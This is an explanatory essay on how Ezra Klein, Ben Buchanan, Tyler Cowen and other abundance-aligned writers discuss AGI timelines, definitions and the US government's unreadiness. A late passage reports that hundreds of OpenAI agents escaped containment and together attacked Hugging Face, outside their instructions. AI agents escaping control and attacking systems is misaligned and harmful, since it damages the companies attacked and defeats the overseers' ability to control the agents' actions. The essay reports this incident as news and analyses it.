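# AGI timelines and government readiness in abundance-aligned podcasts and columns

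## What the abundance writers argue, and what "AGI is near" means

Supporters of the abundance agenda in American politics hold that rich societies, and liberal governments above all, should make it easier to build, invent and supply what people need. They usually write and talk about housing, railways, clean energy and medicine. Since early 2025, several of the writers and podcast hosts who favour the agenda have also had to decide what they make of the claim that AI able to do most of the mental work humans do may be only a few years away. They kept hearing this from people in AI companies and from former White House officials. Anyone who thinks that American public bodies struggle to build a railway has good reason to ask how those bodies would handle a technology that develops much faster.

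The best-known statement of the agenda is Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, published on 18 March 2025. *Abundance* argues that to get the future they want, Americans must "build and invent more of what we need", a thesis Klein and Thompson admit reads as too simple. Their explanation for why this does not happen, which is more contestable, is that an earlier generation's solutions have accumulated and now get in the way. They argue that rules that solved the problems of the 1970s now often block the dense housing and green energy that would solve those of the 2020s, and that laws requiring officials to consider a project's consequences have made projects hard to finish. Thompson told MPR News, in *Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein's new book looks at 'failed liberal policies'* (2025), that over about fifty years liberalism went from a politics of building to a politics of blocking.

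California's high-speed railway is their standard example. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, reports that the state planned to finish it by 2020 and that its cost has risen from $33 billion to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews. The successful counterexample is Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Officials announced it in May 2020, changed the testing requirements, worried about the supply of vials, and had the first vaccines seven months later. The government was very active in that programme, so abundance is not the same as deregulation.

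Commonweal's reviewer pointed out that the book is also not a policy manual. Klein and Thompson ask what is scarce that should be plentiful and what is hard to build that should be easy, and they leave much of the application to others. Frazier tried to apply these questions to AI three weeks after publication. He asked for public computing power, public stores of training data, more trained people, and special zones where energy projects for data centres would get faster permits. These measures would all give the country more AI, but someone can be enthusiastic about that and still be pessimistic about whether the government could cope with it.

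### State capacity and the $1.7 million toilet

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its staff, data, purchasing and management. It differs from a government's size and funding. Klein illustrated the idea with a public toilet in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), his conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler.

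In 2022 San Francisco was preparing to celebrate the funding of a single toilet in the Noe Valley neighbourhood. It was estimated to cost $1.7 million, although the site already had a water connection. A newspaper reported the figure, and after an uproar the governor took back the state's money and the city's parks chief, Phil Ginsburg, wrote an angry letter explaining the process. Klein went through that letter in a New York Times column, which Artdaily reprinted as *A close examination of the most infamous public toilet in America*. Design and consultation with the neighbourhood would take three to six months, bidding another six, and construction four to six more. Six public offices, including the Arts Commission, had to approve the toilet, as did the electric utility. The city also restricted factory-built structures on larger bond-funded projects, and it was boycotting business with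 30 other states over their laws on abortion, voting and gay rights.

Nobody had asked for the whole process behind the toilet. Klein told Cowen that it came from what he calls drift, in which process piles up on process and no one is in a position to say no. Other obstructive procedures are popular, he said, because plenty of residents do want to stop an apartment block on their street. Removing drift should offend few voters, but removing popular procedures takes power away from the people who use them. Klein conceded that the objection that troubles him most concerns the popular kind, because the agenda doesn't settle what to do about citizens' voice, even if the citizens who turn up at planning meetings are a poor sample of the people the decision affects.

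The $1.7 million was an estimate, a detail people tend to leave out when they repeat the story. When the toilet opened, the San Francisco Mayor's Office said in *Mayor Breed Proposes Legislation to Save Time and Money* that the city's own cost was about $200,000. That excludes the unit and its installation, which two company heads donated and which were worth around $260,000 by the numbers in Klein's column. The total, about $460,000, is still well under a third of the estimate. The timing is a better illustration than the headline price, because installing the finished toilet took a week and a half, while the procurement, logistics and permits took about a year.

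One municipal toilet is weak evidence about the federal government, but Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, a book on why public technology projects fail, described a federal case in a panel discussion published by Statecraft. In 2014 the Air Force was trying to put new software on the satellites that run GPS. The project was late and over budget, partly because a bulky piece of message-passing software made the link between ground stations and satellites time out. Everyone involved believed that Congress required this software, but Congress had only told agencies to have a plan for their technology. Officials then wrote guidance that suggested this kind of software, and the suggestion became a requirement as the guidance passed from the federal level to the Defense Department, to the Air Force and finally into a contract. The satellites shipped with the old software. Pahlka calls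 this the "cascade of rigidity". Her remedy is to get the right people, focus them on the right things, and burden them less.

### Who the speakers are

Klein and Thompson are closest to the agenda because they wrote the book on it. Klein is a New York Times columnist and hosts *The Ezra Klein Show*. Thompson, who was a staff writer at The Atlantic when the book came out, hosts the podcast *Plain English* and writes on Substack. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, is a close ally. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, approaches state capacity from the right. He said on the Statecraft panel that Klein and Yglesias translate ideas the right already takes for granted into terms progressive Democrats can accept. Pahlka, who approaches state capacity from the left, did not think he was totally wrong.

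Cowen is less closely aligned with the abundance writers. He described "state capacity libertarianism" in *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He favors markets but thinks they need a strong state, which he distinguishes from a large one. He wrote that many American failures come from excess regulation and many others from a lack of state capacity. Hammond's *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (2020) described its adherents as pro-growth, pro-market people who believe capitalism works better alongside a high-quality government. Klein treats this as Cowen's version of abundance, but their views overlap only partly. When Cowen asked why a true abundance agenda would not abolish Medicare and Medicaid and spend the money on science and birth subsidies, Klein answered that he cares about equity and sees abundance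 as a corrective to liberalism. The two also disagree about laying off federal staff to prepare for AI.

Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center and the Federation of American Scientists, and Santi Ruiz, who runs Statecraft, care mostly about how agencies do their work. They are well placed to explain what "readiness" would involve in the day-to-day work of a government office.

"Abundance-aligned" is therefore a loose label for people who share a complaint about government but disagree about much else. It does not apply to most of their guests and critics. Ben Buchanan, whose warning about AGI on Klein's show set off much of the debate, had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Gary Marcus is an AI researcher and a persistent critic of the industry's claims. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, objects to the AGI framing itself, arguing that it gives governments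 an excuse to neglect the harm that present systems do.

### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Buchanan described artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Klein as a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can. The programme description for The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) describes a system that can beat humans at almost any such task, which is a higher bar.

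Other definitions differ even more. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that measures what AI models can do, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some people prefer an economic test, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 per cent. METR itself uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale whose lowest level, "Emerging AGI", requires only that a system match unskilled humans across non-physical tasks.

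When METR compiled the list, ChatGPT counted as "emerging" AGI on DeepMind's scale because it could do a bit of nearly everything, though worse than a median skilled person in most fields. It was not AGI under OpenAI's charter because it neither worked with much autonomy nor outperformed humans at most paid work. Both classifications were correct under their own definitions, so further testing of ChatGPT would not have reconciled them.

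The same thing happened in public with o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. "I think it is AGI, seriously," Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution, in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). His informal test was to ask it lots of questions, then ask yourself how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. The next day, Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quoted that week, said he did not know whether o3 was AGI, given the problems of defining the term. He suggested "Jagged AGI" for a system superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others.

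Much stronger models have not ended the dispute. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this model", as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI made no formal claim of that kind in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had not defined AGI, then gave a ten-point definition and said that Astra met one or two of the points, as Business Today reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

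Benchmarks are limited evidence of AGI. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound in a way the world is not. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. That is real progress towards the "autonomous" half of OpenAI's definition, but it does not fully meet it.

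Transformative AI is a different idea, defined by its effects. The term covers AI that changes the economy and public life on a historic scale, usually compared to the industrial revolution, whether or not the system meets anyone's definition of AGI. AGI could arrive without quickly transforming society. In his post on o3, Cowen declared that AGI was here but added that it was "not much of a social event per se", since people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. Systems that fall short of AGI could also have large effects. Klein told Cowen that he expected AI to improve drug development a great deal within five to ten years, partly through narrow systems.

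A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. A timeline needs an event, a date and a level of confidence to be worth debating, but people usually leave out at least one of these in conversation. Klein introduced the Buchanan episode by saying that people were telling him AGI would come in a couple of years, during President Trump's term. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, reported Buchanan's view that transformative AI would likely arrive before the end of the decade. These forecasts name different events and deadlines, so a listener could accept either one and doubt the other, and only Lee's version includes a probability word ("likely").

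### Main episodes and columns

The debate took shape within about six weeks in spring 2025, and the release of Astra revived the argument over definitions in September 2026.

- **4 March 2025:** Klein interviews Buchanan on The Ezra Klein Show.
- **March 2025:** Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, and Lee, on Understanding AI, respond to the interview.
- **7 March 2025:** Cowen records his interview with Klein for Conversations with Tyler.
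- **18 March 2025:** Klein and Thompson publish *Abundance*.
- **April 2025:** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes *AI 2027*, a scenario that narrates a path to superhuman AI within a few years.
- **9 April 2025:** Frazier applies the abundance argument to AI policy.
- **16 and 17 April 2025:** Cowen calls o3 AGI on Marginal Revolution, and Marcus rejects the claim.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman, Huang and Marcus dispute whether AGI has arrived.

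## Ezra Klein, Ben Buchanan and the warning that government is not ready

Klein opened the 4 March 2025 episode of his New York Times podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, by describing strange conversations he had been having for a couple of months, in which people from AI labs and from government told him, independently of one another, that AGI was about to arrive. They had previously expected it in five to ten years, or ten to fifteen, but now expected it in two or three because of the products they were releasing and what they were seeing at work.

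Klein said of his callers, "I think they're right." By AGI they meant AI that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, better than most people can. Klein told doubtful listeners to question their doubt, since a lot of what he was describing already existed. He thought there was a good chance that AI would prove to be what mattered most about the period.

He also said that "we're not prepared", partly because it wasn't clear what preparing would mean. Nobody knew how labour markets would respond, which country would reach AGI first, or what it would mean for war and peace. Klein was describing a government that had not prepared and did not know how to. The warning could therefore come to nothing if AGI did not arrive when predicted, or if it did but the people who believed the warning had never worked out what to do.

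Klein said he invited Buchanan, who had called him after the Biden administration ended, partly because Buchanan did not work for an AI lab, so no lab was paying him to say that the technology was coming. Buchanan had also been at the centre of federal AI policy, especially on national security and staying ahead of China. Another reason was that the government had just changed hands. Klein said that Elon Musk, Vice President J.D. Vance and the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had very strong views on AI, and that the new team would probably be in power when AGI or something like it arrived.

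### What Buchanan predicted

Buchanan's forecast was more careful than the episode's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency, and thought the label AGI would fit them, although he doesn't love the term. He was not sure that "we'll quite see" a system that fully meets his definition "in the next four years or so", but he expected something like it, with remarkable breadth and the ability to exceed humans in some cases, more or less regardless of the field.

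Klein offered a plainer version: systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts of" such jobs, which is a large qualification. If a system does the key parts of an analyst's job, an employer may need fewer analysts, but it still needs some, and it needs managers who can tell which parts to hand over. Buchanan was predicting less than Klein's callers, who expected a machine that beats most people at anything done on a computer. He is therefore weaker support for the two-to-three-year forecast than the way he was presented suggests. Marcus complained that Klein had declared AGI imminent "with too much certainty", a criticism that applies better to Klein than to Buchanan.

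Buchanan's main evidence was what he called trend lines. He said they looked very clear from the White House, where he was "decidedly not in a corporate position", though people often dismiss talk of AGI as corporate hype. He did not say whether he meant trends in test scores, computing power or something else. He added that today's systems are the worst we will ever have, and that people who don't use them probably don't appreciate how good they already are.

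Klein's own evidence was more concrete and more anecdotal. He had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long research briefs, for a report on the tension between James Madison's constitutional design and today's nationalised, polarised parties. Within minutes it produced one he judged at least as good as the median report his research teams could produce in days. People at firms that write a lot of software had also told him that, by the end of that year or the next, humans would no longer write most code. Klein employs people to do this kind of research and knows what it normally looks like, though one good report doesn't establish a trend.

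Klein's callers may have been less independent of one another than he suggested. People in AI labs, the researchers who follow them and the officials who regulate them all look at much the same models and results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Similarly, Buchanan worked for the government, but much of what he knew about the newest systems must have come from the companies building them. He nearly said so himself when he explained why AI is unusual.

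### A technology the government did not pay for

Buchanan argued that AI is the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department did not fund. His examples of earlier ones were nuclear weapons, space, the early internet, the microprocessor, large-scale aviation, radar and GPS. Private companies did much of the inventing, but public money gave officials an understanding of each technology and some power to shape its development, which they don't have by default with AI.

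This is the best argument in the interview for taking the warning seriously, because it doesn't depend on a date. If officials learn what a system can do only when a company chooses to tell them, they will be late whether AGI takes three years or fifteen. Buchanan said the labs also kept telling him that something very powerful was coming sooner than he thought, and that the government should get ready. They rarely lobbied him for particular policies. The closest they came to a specific request was for electricity, which they were struggling to get in the United States.

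The lack of public funding also left a gap in security. A military programme has rules about who may enter the building and what they may carry. AI labs grew up without those rules, although their models are very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Buchanan worried about hackers, and also about San Francisco house parties, where people from the labs talk to some degree about the techniques behind a model, even though they don't share the model itself. Klein said that people at the companies know this is a problem and find it really annoying to work in a truly secure way. Buchanan agreed that it was annoying, having spent four years working in a room where he couldn't bring his phone.

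### Hackers and satellite images

When Klein asked what would be so bad about China getting to AGI first, Buchanan started with cyber operations, which he defined as breaking into an adversary's network to collect information. AI can find and exploit the flaw that lets the intruder in, and it can analyse what the intruder takes, which may be far more than people could read. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had run an AI Cyber Challenge to test these abilities. Klein added that a state can have many more AI hackers than human ones.

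AI also helps defenders write safer code and detect intruders sooner. Buchanan worried about the transition, when attackers have the new tools and many of the systems they attack are old. He was fairly relaxed about phones, because their makers push security updates regularly and even bundle them with new emojis to get people to install them. He worried most about power systems and server mainframes that might be two decades old. The danger depends partly on how fast an organisation can replace its software, and the Air Force's trouble with the GPS satellites suggests that parts of the federal government will be slow.

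His other main example was satellite imagery. Klein said people who knew the field had told him that intelligence agencies face a huge choke point because they collect far more data than their analysts and fairly rudimentary programs can examine. Buchanan confirmed that the United States does not have enough people to go through its satellite images, and said it would be a terrible job if it did. He said AI could scan pictures of shipping lanes and trouble spots, then pass the most interesting ones to a person. He accepted that software already does this in some sense, but argued that more capable software would extract a bigger advantage from the same data.

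Klein argued that the incentive to spy goes up once machines can read everything the government collects, because each extra intercepted message or photograph is worth more than it was when analysts couldn't keep up. Buchanan largely agreed, which was why he wanted firm legal limits on what the government collects, especially about its own citizens.

Klein also cited an essay in which Hammond pointed out that many laws would be extremely constricting if the state could enforce them perfectly. Legislators wrote them knowing that police and inspectors are scarce. Buchanan found the prospect terrifying in China, where AI could give the state a level of control it has never had over so large a country. He also had grave concerns about American law enforcement, and said the administration had asked the Justice Department to draw up principles for using AI in criminal justice. On this view, a government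 that adopted AI quickly without limits on its use would also be unready.

None of these examples requires AGI. A program that sorts satellite pictures can be quite narrow, and a hacking system doesn't need unrelated skills such as legal writing. The security case is therefore stronger than the forecast that introduced it, since officials could have good reason to update old power systems and protect the labs even if Klein's callers were wrong by ten years. For the same reason, the examples are poor evidence that AGI is near.

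### A vast premise and modest proposals

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Buchanan called basically the national security equivalent of an executive order. He said it identified automated intelligence analysis as fundamentally important, expressed the government's wish to help protect the AI labs, and listed at some length what the United States would not do with AI. Biden had about three months left in office, which Buchanan admitted was little time to build on the memorandum. He hoped the Trump administration, which had not repealed it when he spoke, would prioritize the labs' security.

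The other measures Buchanan described were limited. Starting in October 2022, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for cyber, biological and accident risks under voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. It required a few leading labs to share the results of their safety tests. In its last week, it issued an order to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. Apart from the rule on sharing test results, Buchanan said, it "did not put anything close to regulation in place".

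Klein found this hard to square with the premise. People sit down with him, he said, and announce that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history will land within two or three years. He asks what we should do, "and then things get a little hazy". He wondered whether the policy debate was about anything, if something so big was coming and nobody could explain what to do about it except, maybe, control the export of chips. (Timothy B. Lee had the same reaction and titled his Understanding AI response to the interview accordingly.)

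Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. He gave the example of 19-year-olds studying marketing, whose future work he said AI could already do perfectly well. Established firms would adapt slowly, he said, but new ones might start with one person overseeing seven AI systems, and unemployment among marketing graduates might triple. Buchanan said the White House had talked to economists about such problems in 2023 and 2024. He said officials knew the disruption would not come during Biden's term and that any robust response would require Congress, which "was just not in the cards", so the work was more of an intellectual exercise than a policy one. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises.

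He then asked whether anyone had even had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write a brief of options. Buchanan said no, because they first had to overcome the obstacles to government use of AI. Klein called that "slightly damning". The detail supports Klein's case better than most of the larger claims in the interview, because it shows that the officials most convinced that AI would transform office work could not use it freely in their own offices.

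Buchanan defended his modest proposals as a matter of intellectual humility. He said a person can look at the lines on a graph and conclude that a transformative technology is coming pretty soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 and 2028. In his view, officials need some understanding of what they are doing and why before they act. In the meantime, they can take steps that make sense in most futures and build institutions that let their successors decide well. He said the decisions ahead include whether companies should remain free to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run and modify the model), whether voluntary safety testing should become mandatory, and which safeguards on military AI should stay.

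That is a reasonable defence of not writing detailed rules for systems that don't exist yet, but it is less convincing on jobs. Klein had granted that nobody knew what form the disruption would take, and he asked only for some ideas "on the shelf" in case it was severe. Writing down options doesn't commit anyone to using them, and uncertainty is a reason to write down more. Buchanan did not really contest this. He shared Klein's doubts about retraining, had reservations about a universal basic income because he thinks work gives people dignity, and said that many people in the White House had been deeply dissatisfied with the available answers.

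Klein and Buchanan disagreed about the chip controls, which Buchanan called "robustly good". Buchanan saw them as a way to slow China, keep an American lead and use that lead to work on safety. Klein thought it "pretty damn antagonistic" to cut the other largest power off from the central technology of the next era, and feared that it would make China compete harder. He described AI as a powerful ally that America did not understand but was racing to bring in, mainly so that China would not get there first. Buchanan answered that refusing to sell your best technology is not a declaration of war, and that the administration had also opened a dialogue with China on AI, for which he flew to Geneva. Neither of them could show how China would have behaved without the controls.

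### How Klein's view changed from 2023 to 2026

Klein had not always expected AGI so soon. His first big piece on AI for the Times, in 2023, was titled "This Changes Everything", and he still stood by that judgement at the end of 2025. But AI could change everything without becoming AGI, and Klein told Rob Wiblin in a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, that he still had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI would come any time soon. He was waiting to see the next jump in language models and was not convinced that it would be big.

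Klein's view of government in that interview was close to the one he later put to Buchanan. "Policy is a lagging field," he told Wiblin, and it does not stay ahead of exponential curves. He expected Congress to do little about AI until something went wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. Legislators would then use whatever ideas were available, so people who worried about AI needed to have tested ideas "on the shelf" and to know the few members and staff who would write the bill. He wanted public institutions with high pay scales and about 300 excellent AI experts. When he used the shelf phrase with Buchanan, he had been asking for such ideas for almost two years.

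Klein also told Wiblin that what policy can do depends on "takeoff", the field's term for how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is more or less vertical, he said, policy will lag so far behind that there is almost nothing to do but hope for the best. If it is more modest, which he thought more likely, institutions can grow alongside the technology. So an earlier date for AGI makes preparation more urgent but may also make it less useful. Klein later forecast that AGI was two or three years off and still wanted government to prepare for it, which makes sense only if he expected its effects to spread more slowly than the technology itself developed.

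In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, a 19 December 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Klein said he thought society was at some kind of hinge and that the fundamental change had already begun. He did not believe that an AI would wake up one night, improve itself and become a "machine god" by morning or over the following six months, because "there's way too much friction in the world". He put no date on AGI and said he was letting his views stay "soft and fluid".

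Klein had also changed his view since March of what people should fear. He took the risk of human extinction seriously but did not think focusing on it was the best way to reduce it. He thought a gradual loss of control was extremely possible, in which people hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until after some decades, or sooner, nobody understands the systems that run large parts of society. His remedy was for government to practice on easier problems first. He compared regulation to weight training, in which people should start with hand weights rather than a world-record deadlift, and said government should start with measures such as rules on the AI companions that seven-year-olds can talk to. If it couldn't manage that, he saw little point in imagining that it would find an answer to extinction.

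On that programme he did offer some proposals. He wanted ways to detect what new systems can do and whether the labs are secure against spies, strict limits and age checks for products that children use, and attention to the job market, where he expected work to become more dehumanised before mass unemployment appeared. This is more than Buchanan had offered on everyday life, but it is not a full policy agenda. Klein said that he had spoken to many of the plausible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, and that they expected trouble in the labour market but were not sure they had a good policy for it.

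He also had an explanation for why the warning produced so little action. Policymakers tell him they have three goals for AI, which he summarised as "make it fast, make it safe, make it ours". Beating China comes first, and officials have persuaded themselves that winning also makes the technology safe. Winning requires speed, so they discard safety measures that slow development. If that is right, convincing more officials that AGI is near could make them hurry instead of prepare. Yet the Trump administration was inconsistent even about China. Klein was surprised that it was now selling advanced chips there, which loosened the one measure Buchanan had called robustly good.

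By 2026 Klein could base his warnings more on what AI was already doing. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, written after the attack, quotes Klein from a recent episode of his podcast. He argued that physical infrastructure now sits on top of code, so it is critical that AIs act reliably in the digital world, "and right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". The senior editor who wrote the article rarely agrees with Klein and was embarrassed to admit that he was right.

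The attack supports part of what Klein and Buchanan discussed in March 2025, when Klein worried that AI hackers would far outnumber human ones. They mostly pictured hostile states directing those hackers, but the ones in this attack belonged to an American company and had acted outside their instructions. That makes Buchanan's point about who understands the technology more pressing, because the government would have to learn of such a failure from the company responsible or from the victim.

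### The objection that talk of AGI serves the companies

The AI Now Institute cites the Buchanan interview several times in its case against the way of thinking behind it. The institute argues that companies building very large models constantly say AGI is close because the claim is central to how they attract investment. The companies add that if one of them doesn't build AGI, another will. According to the institute, officials then come to see the race as having its own momentum, which they can help along but not redirect, and this gives them an excuse for inaction.

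AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a benefit that large can justify almost any sacrifice. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that humans won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway and AGI might solve it. AI Now also recalls the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money on broad advances in AI. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field, much as officials now fear China. The programme failed to meet its own goals.

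Buchanan can partly answer the question about motives. No lab was paying him, and he told Klein it was "simply not true" that the companies had asked for the rule on sharing test results. They hadn't known it was coming, and not all of them were thrilled. But AI Now's argument is about who gains from a belief, and people can sincerely hold a belief that makes others rich. Its charge that Washington acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump fits Buchanan's account fairly well. Some chief executives estimated that complying with the rule he defended took about one day of an employee's work, while the companies' main practical request, for electricity, led to an executive order.

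The charge that talk of AGI excuses inaction is harder to apply to Klein, who spent much of the interview complaining about inaction. He already knew of this criticism in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI ethics see those who warn about superintelligence as participants, knowingly or not, in a "ridiculous hype system" that funnels money to a few companies. His later advice to start with children and workplaces is close to what AI Now wants. The charge applies more easily to Buchanan, who had no plan for jobs partly because the problem would arrive after Biden left office. He could fairly reply that Congress was the bigger obstacle, and that it fails to act on many problems that nobody connects with AGI.

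AI Now also misses part of what Klein said about rebuilding government, presenting him as describing a general sentiment that the state will inevitably need to be taken apart for the age of AGI. Klein was passing on what people in and around the Trump administration had told him about DOGE. He said he did not buy the argument about DOGE itself, though he agreed that the government was too slow.

AI Now cites a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That counts against the confidence of Klein's callers. It counts less against Buchanan, who doubted that a system meeting the full definition of AGI would arrive within four years and whose security examples don't require one. The researchers were also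 judging whether current approaches would produce AGI, not when it would arrive, and they answered before the models of the past year and a half existed.

Of AI Now's points, Klein and Buchanan do least to answer the one about expertise. AI Now argues that when AGI dominates the discussion, people who build or understand the technology become the authorities on medicine and work, while nurses and other workers are treated as people the transition happens to. In the interview, Klein and Buchanan mostly discuss workers as a group that someone will need to protect. Buchanan did say that workers should have "a seat at the table", a phrase he noted both Biden and Vance had used, but in AI Now's experience such seats are often nominal and come too late.

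Critics have kept making versions of this argument as the models have improved. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate and deny that AGI promises a bureaucracy without humans.

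Klein's best reply to the charge of inevitability may be one he gave before he expected AGI so soon. In 2023 he told Wiblin that "we're going to slow you down" was a losing political position, but that government could require companies to meet a standard before they released a product. It could make them explain how their systems reach decisions, which they did not yet know how to do, or hold them liable for harm they should reasonably have foreseen. Either rule would slow the companies down for a reason voters already accept for products such as microwaves. By December 2025 he thought that stopping progress on AI was neither plausible nor necessarily desirable, but the 2023 proposals do not require stopping it. They depend on Congress being able to influence the pace of AI, and AI Now complains that talk of AGI makes people forget that it can.

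## What AI developers told the same hosts

Klein valued Buchanan's account partly because no AI company was paying him. People who build AI know more about the newest systems, but they profit when others believe that progress is fast. Klein interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cowen, Klein and Thompson each interviewed Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark, a former journalist who did policy work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Clark also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter that Klein counts among his main sources on what new models can do.

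In The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), Klein summarised Amodei's view as that the systems of science fiction were two to five years away. Amodei disliked the term AGI and compared it to driving to Chicago, where people stop talking about Chicago once they arrive and ask which street they want. Klein asked when an AI could plan his son's fifth birthday party, book the room and order the cake. Amodei said such jobs can involve 20 or 30 linked steps, so small error rates add up. (A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time.) He guessed that reliable agents were one to four generations of models away, or 3 to 24 months, and agreed with Klein that coding agents would improve fastest.

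He was right about code. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, ten months later, and Klein's interview with Clark, released on 24 February 2026, was entirely about agents.

### What Clark said agents can do

Klein began The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026) by saying that people were no longer always talking about AI in the future tense. He said an index of software company shares had fallen by 20 per cent, and engineers he had known for years, who were sceptical of AI hype, were emailing him that they didn't see how their jobs could exist in a year or two.

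Clark defined an agent as a language model that can use tools and work for you over time, a bit like a colleague who takes an instruction and goes away to do the job. Over Christmas he had asked Claude Code to build a predator-prey simulation, something he had once programmed himself as a hobby. Claude Code produced a better version than his in about ten minutes. He thought that version would have taken a skilled programmer several hours or even days.

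Clark's first attempt produced buggy software because he had described what he wanted in one careless paragraph. He then told Claude to interview him about the program and write a detailed specification, and the second attempt worked. Clark said people go wrong by treating the agent as a knowledgeable person when it is more like an extremely literal one. The instructions have to include everything the agent needs, because it won't ask the questions a colleague would.

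Klein wasn't sure that AI agents made people more productive. He said he found it hard to tell real gains in ability from people enjoying a new technology and bragging about how many agents they had running. Clark described a colleague who sets five copies of Claude to work on research questions, goes for a run, then has two more copies study the results. Klein replied that he can't prepare for an interview by reading a report from his producers, because he gets his ideas from doing the reading himself. He worried that people would spend their days absorbing "B-level reports" and learn very little.

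Clark answered that most people can do only two to four hours of really creative work a day, and that agents can take over much of the rest. He had used one to check that every meeting in his calendar had a document attached, a chore from which nobody learned anything. He conceded that some people would end up with a "junk food work experience", looking productive without learning. The calendar example is convincing but small, and none of his examples included a measurement of anyone's output. According to The Ezra Klein Show's own notes for the episode, it isn't clear yet whether these models make their users meaningfully more productive.

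### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

When Klein asked how much of Anthropic's code Claude now wrote, Clark said "comfortably the majority". He said Claude wrote almost all of Claude Code, and that its share of the whole company's code could reach 99 per cent by the end of 2026 if things sped up a lot. He added that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, says he no longer codes. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cherny had said the same in public a month earlier.

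Anthropic's forecasts about code have been right about the direction but too early. In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, and Amodei may have meant only his own company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested that narrower reading seven months after the prediction and still concluded that it had not come true. By May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to VibeCodeHQ's summary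 of an Anthropic paper.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. Redwood Research's author guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very little value. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but the median guess in a poll of 130 staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

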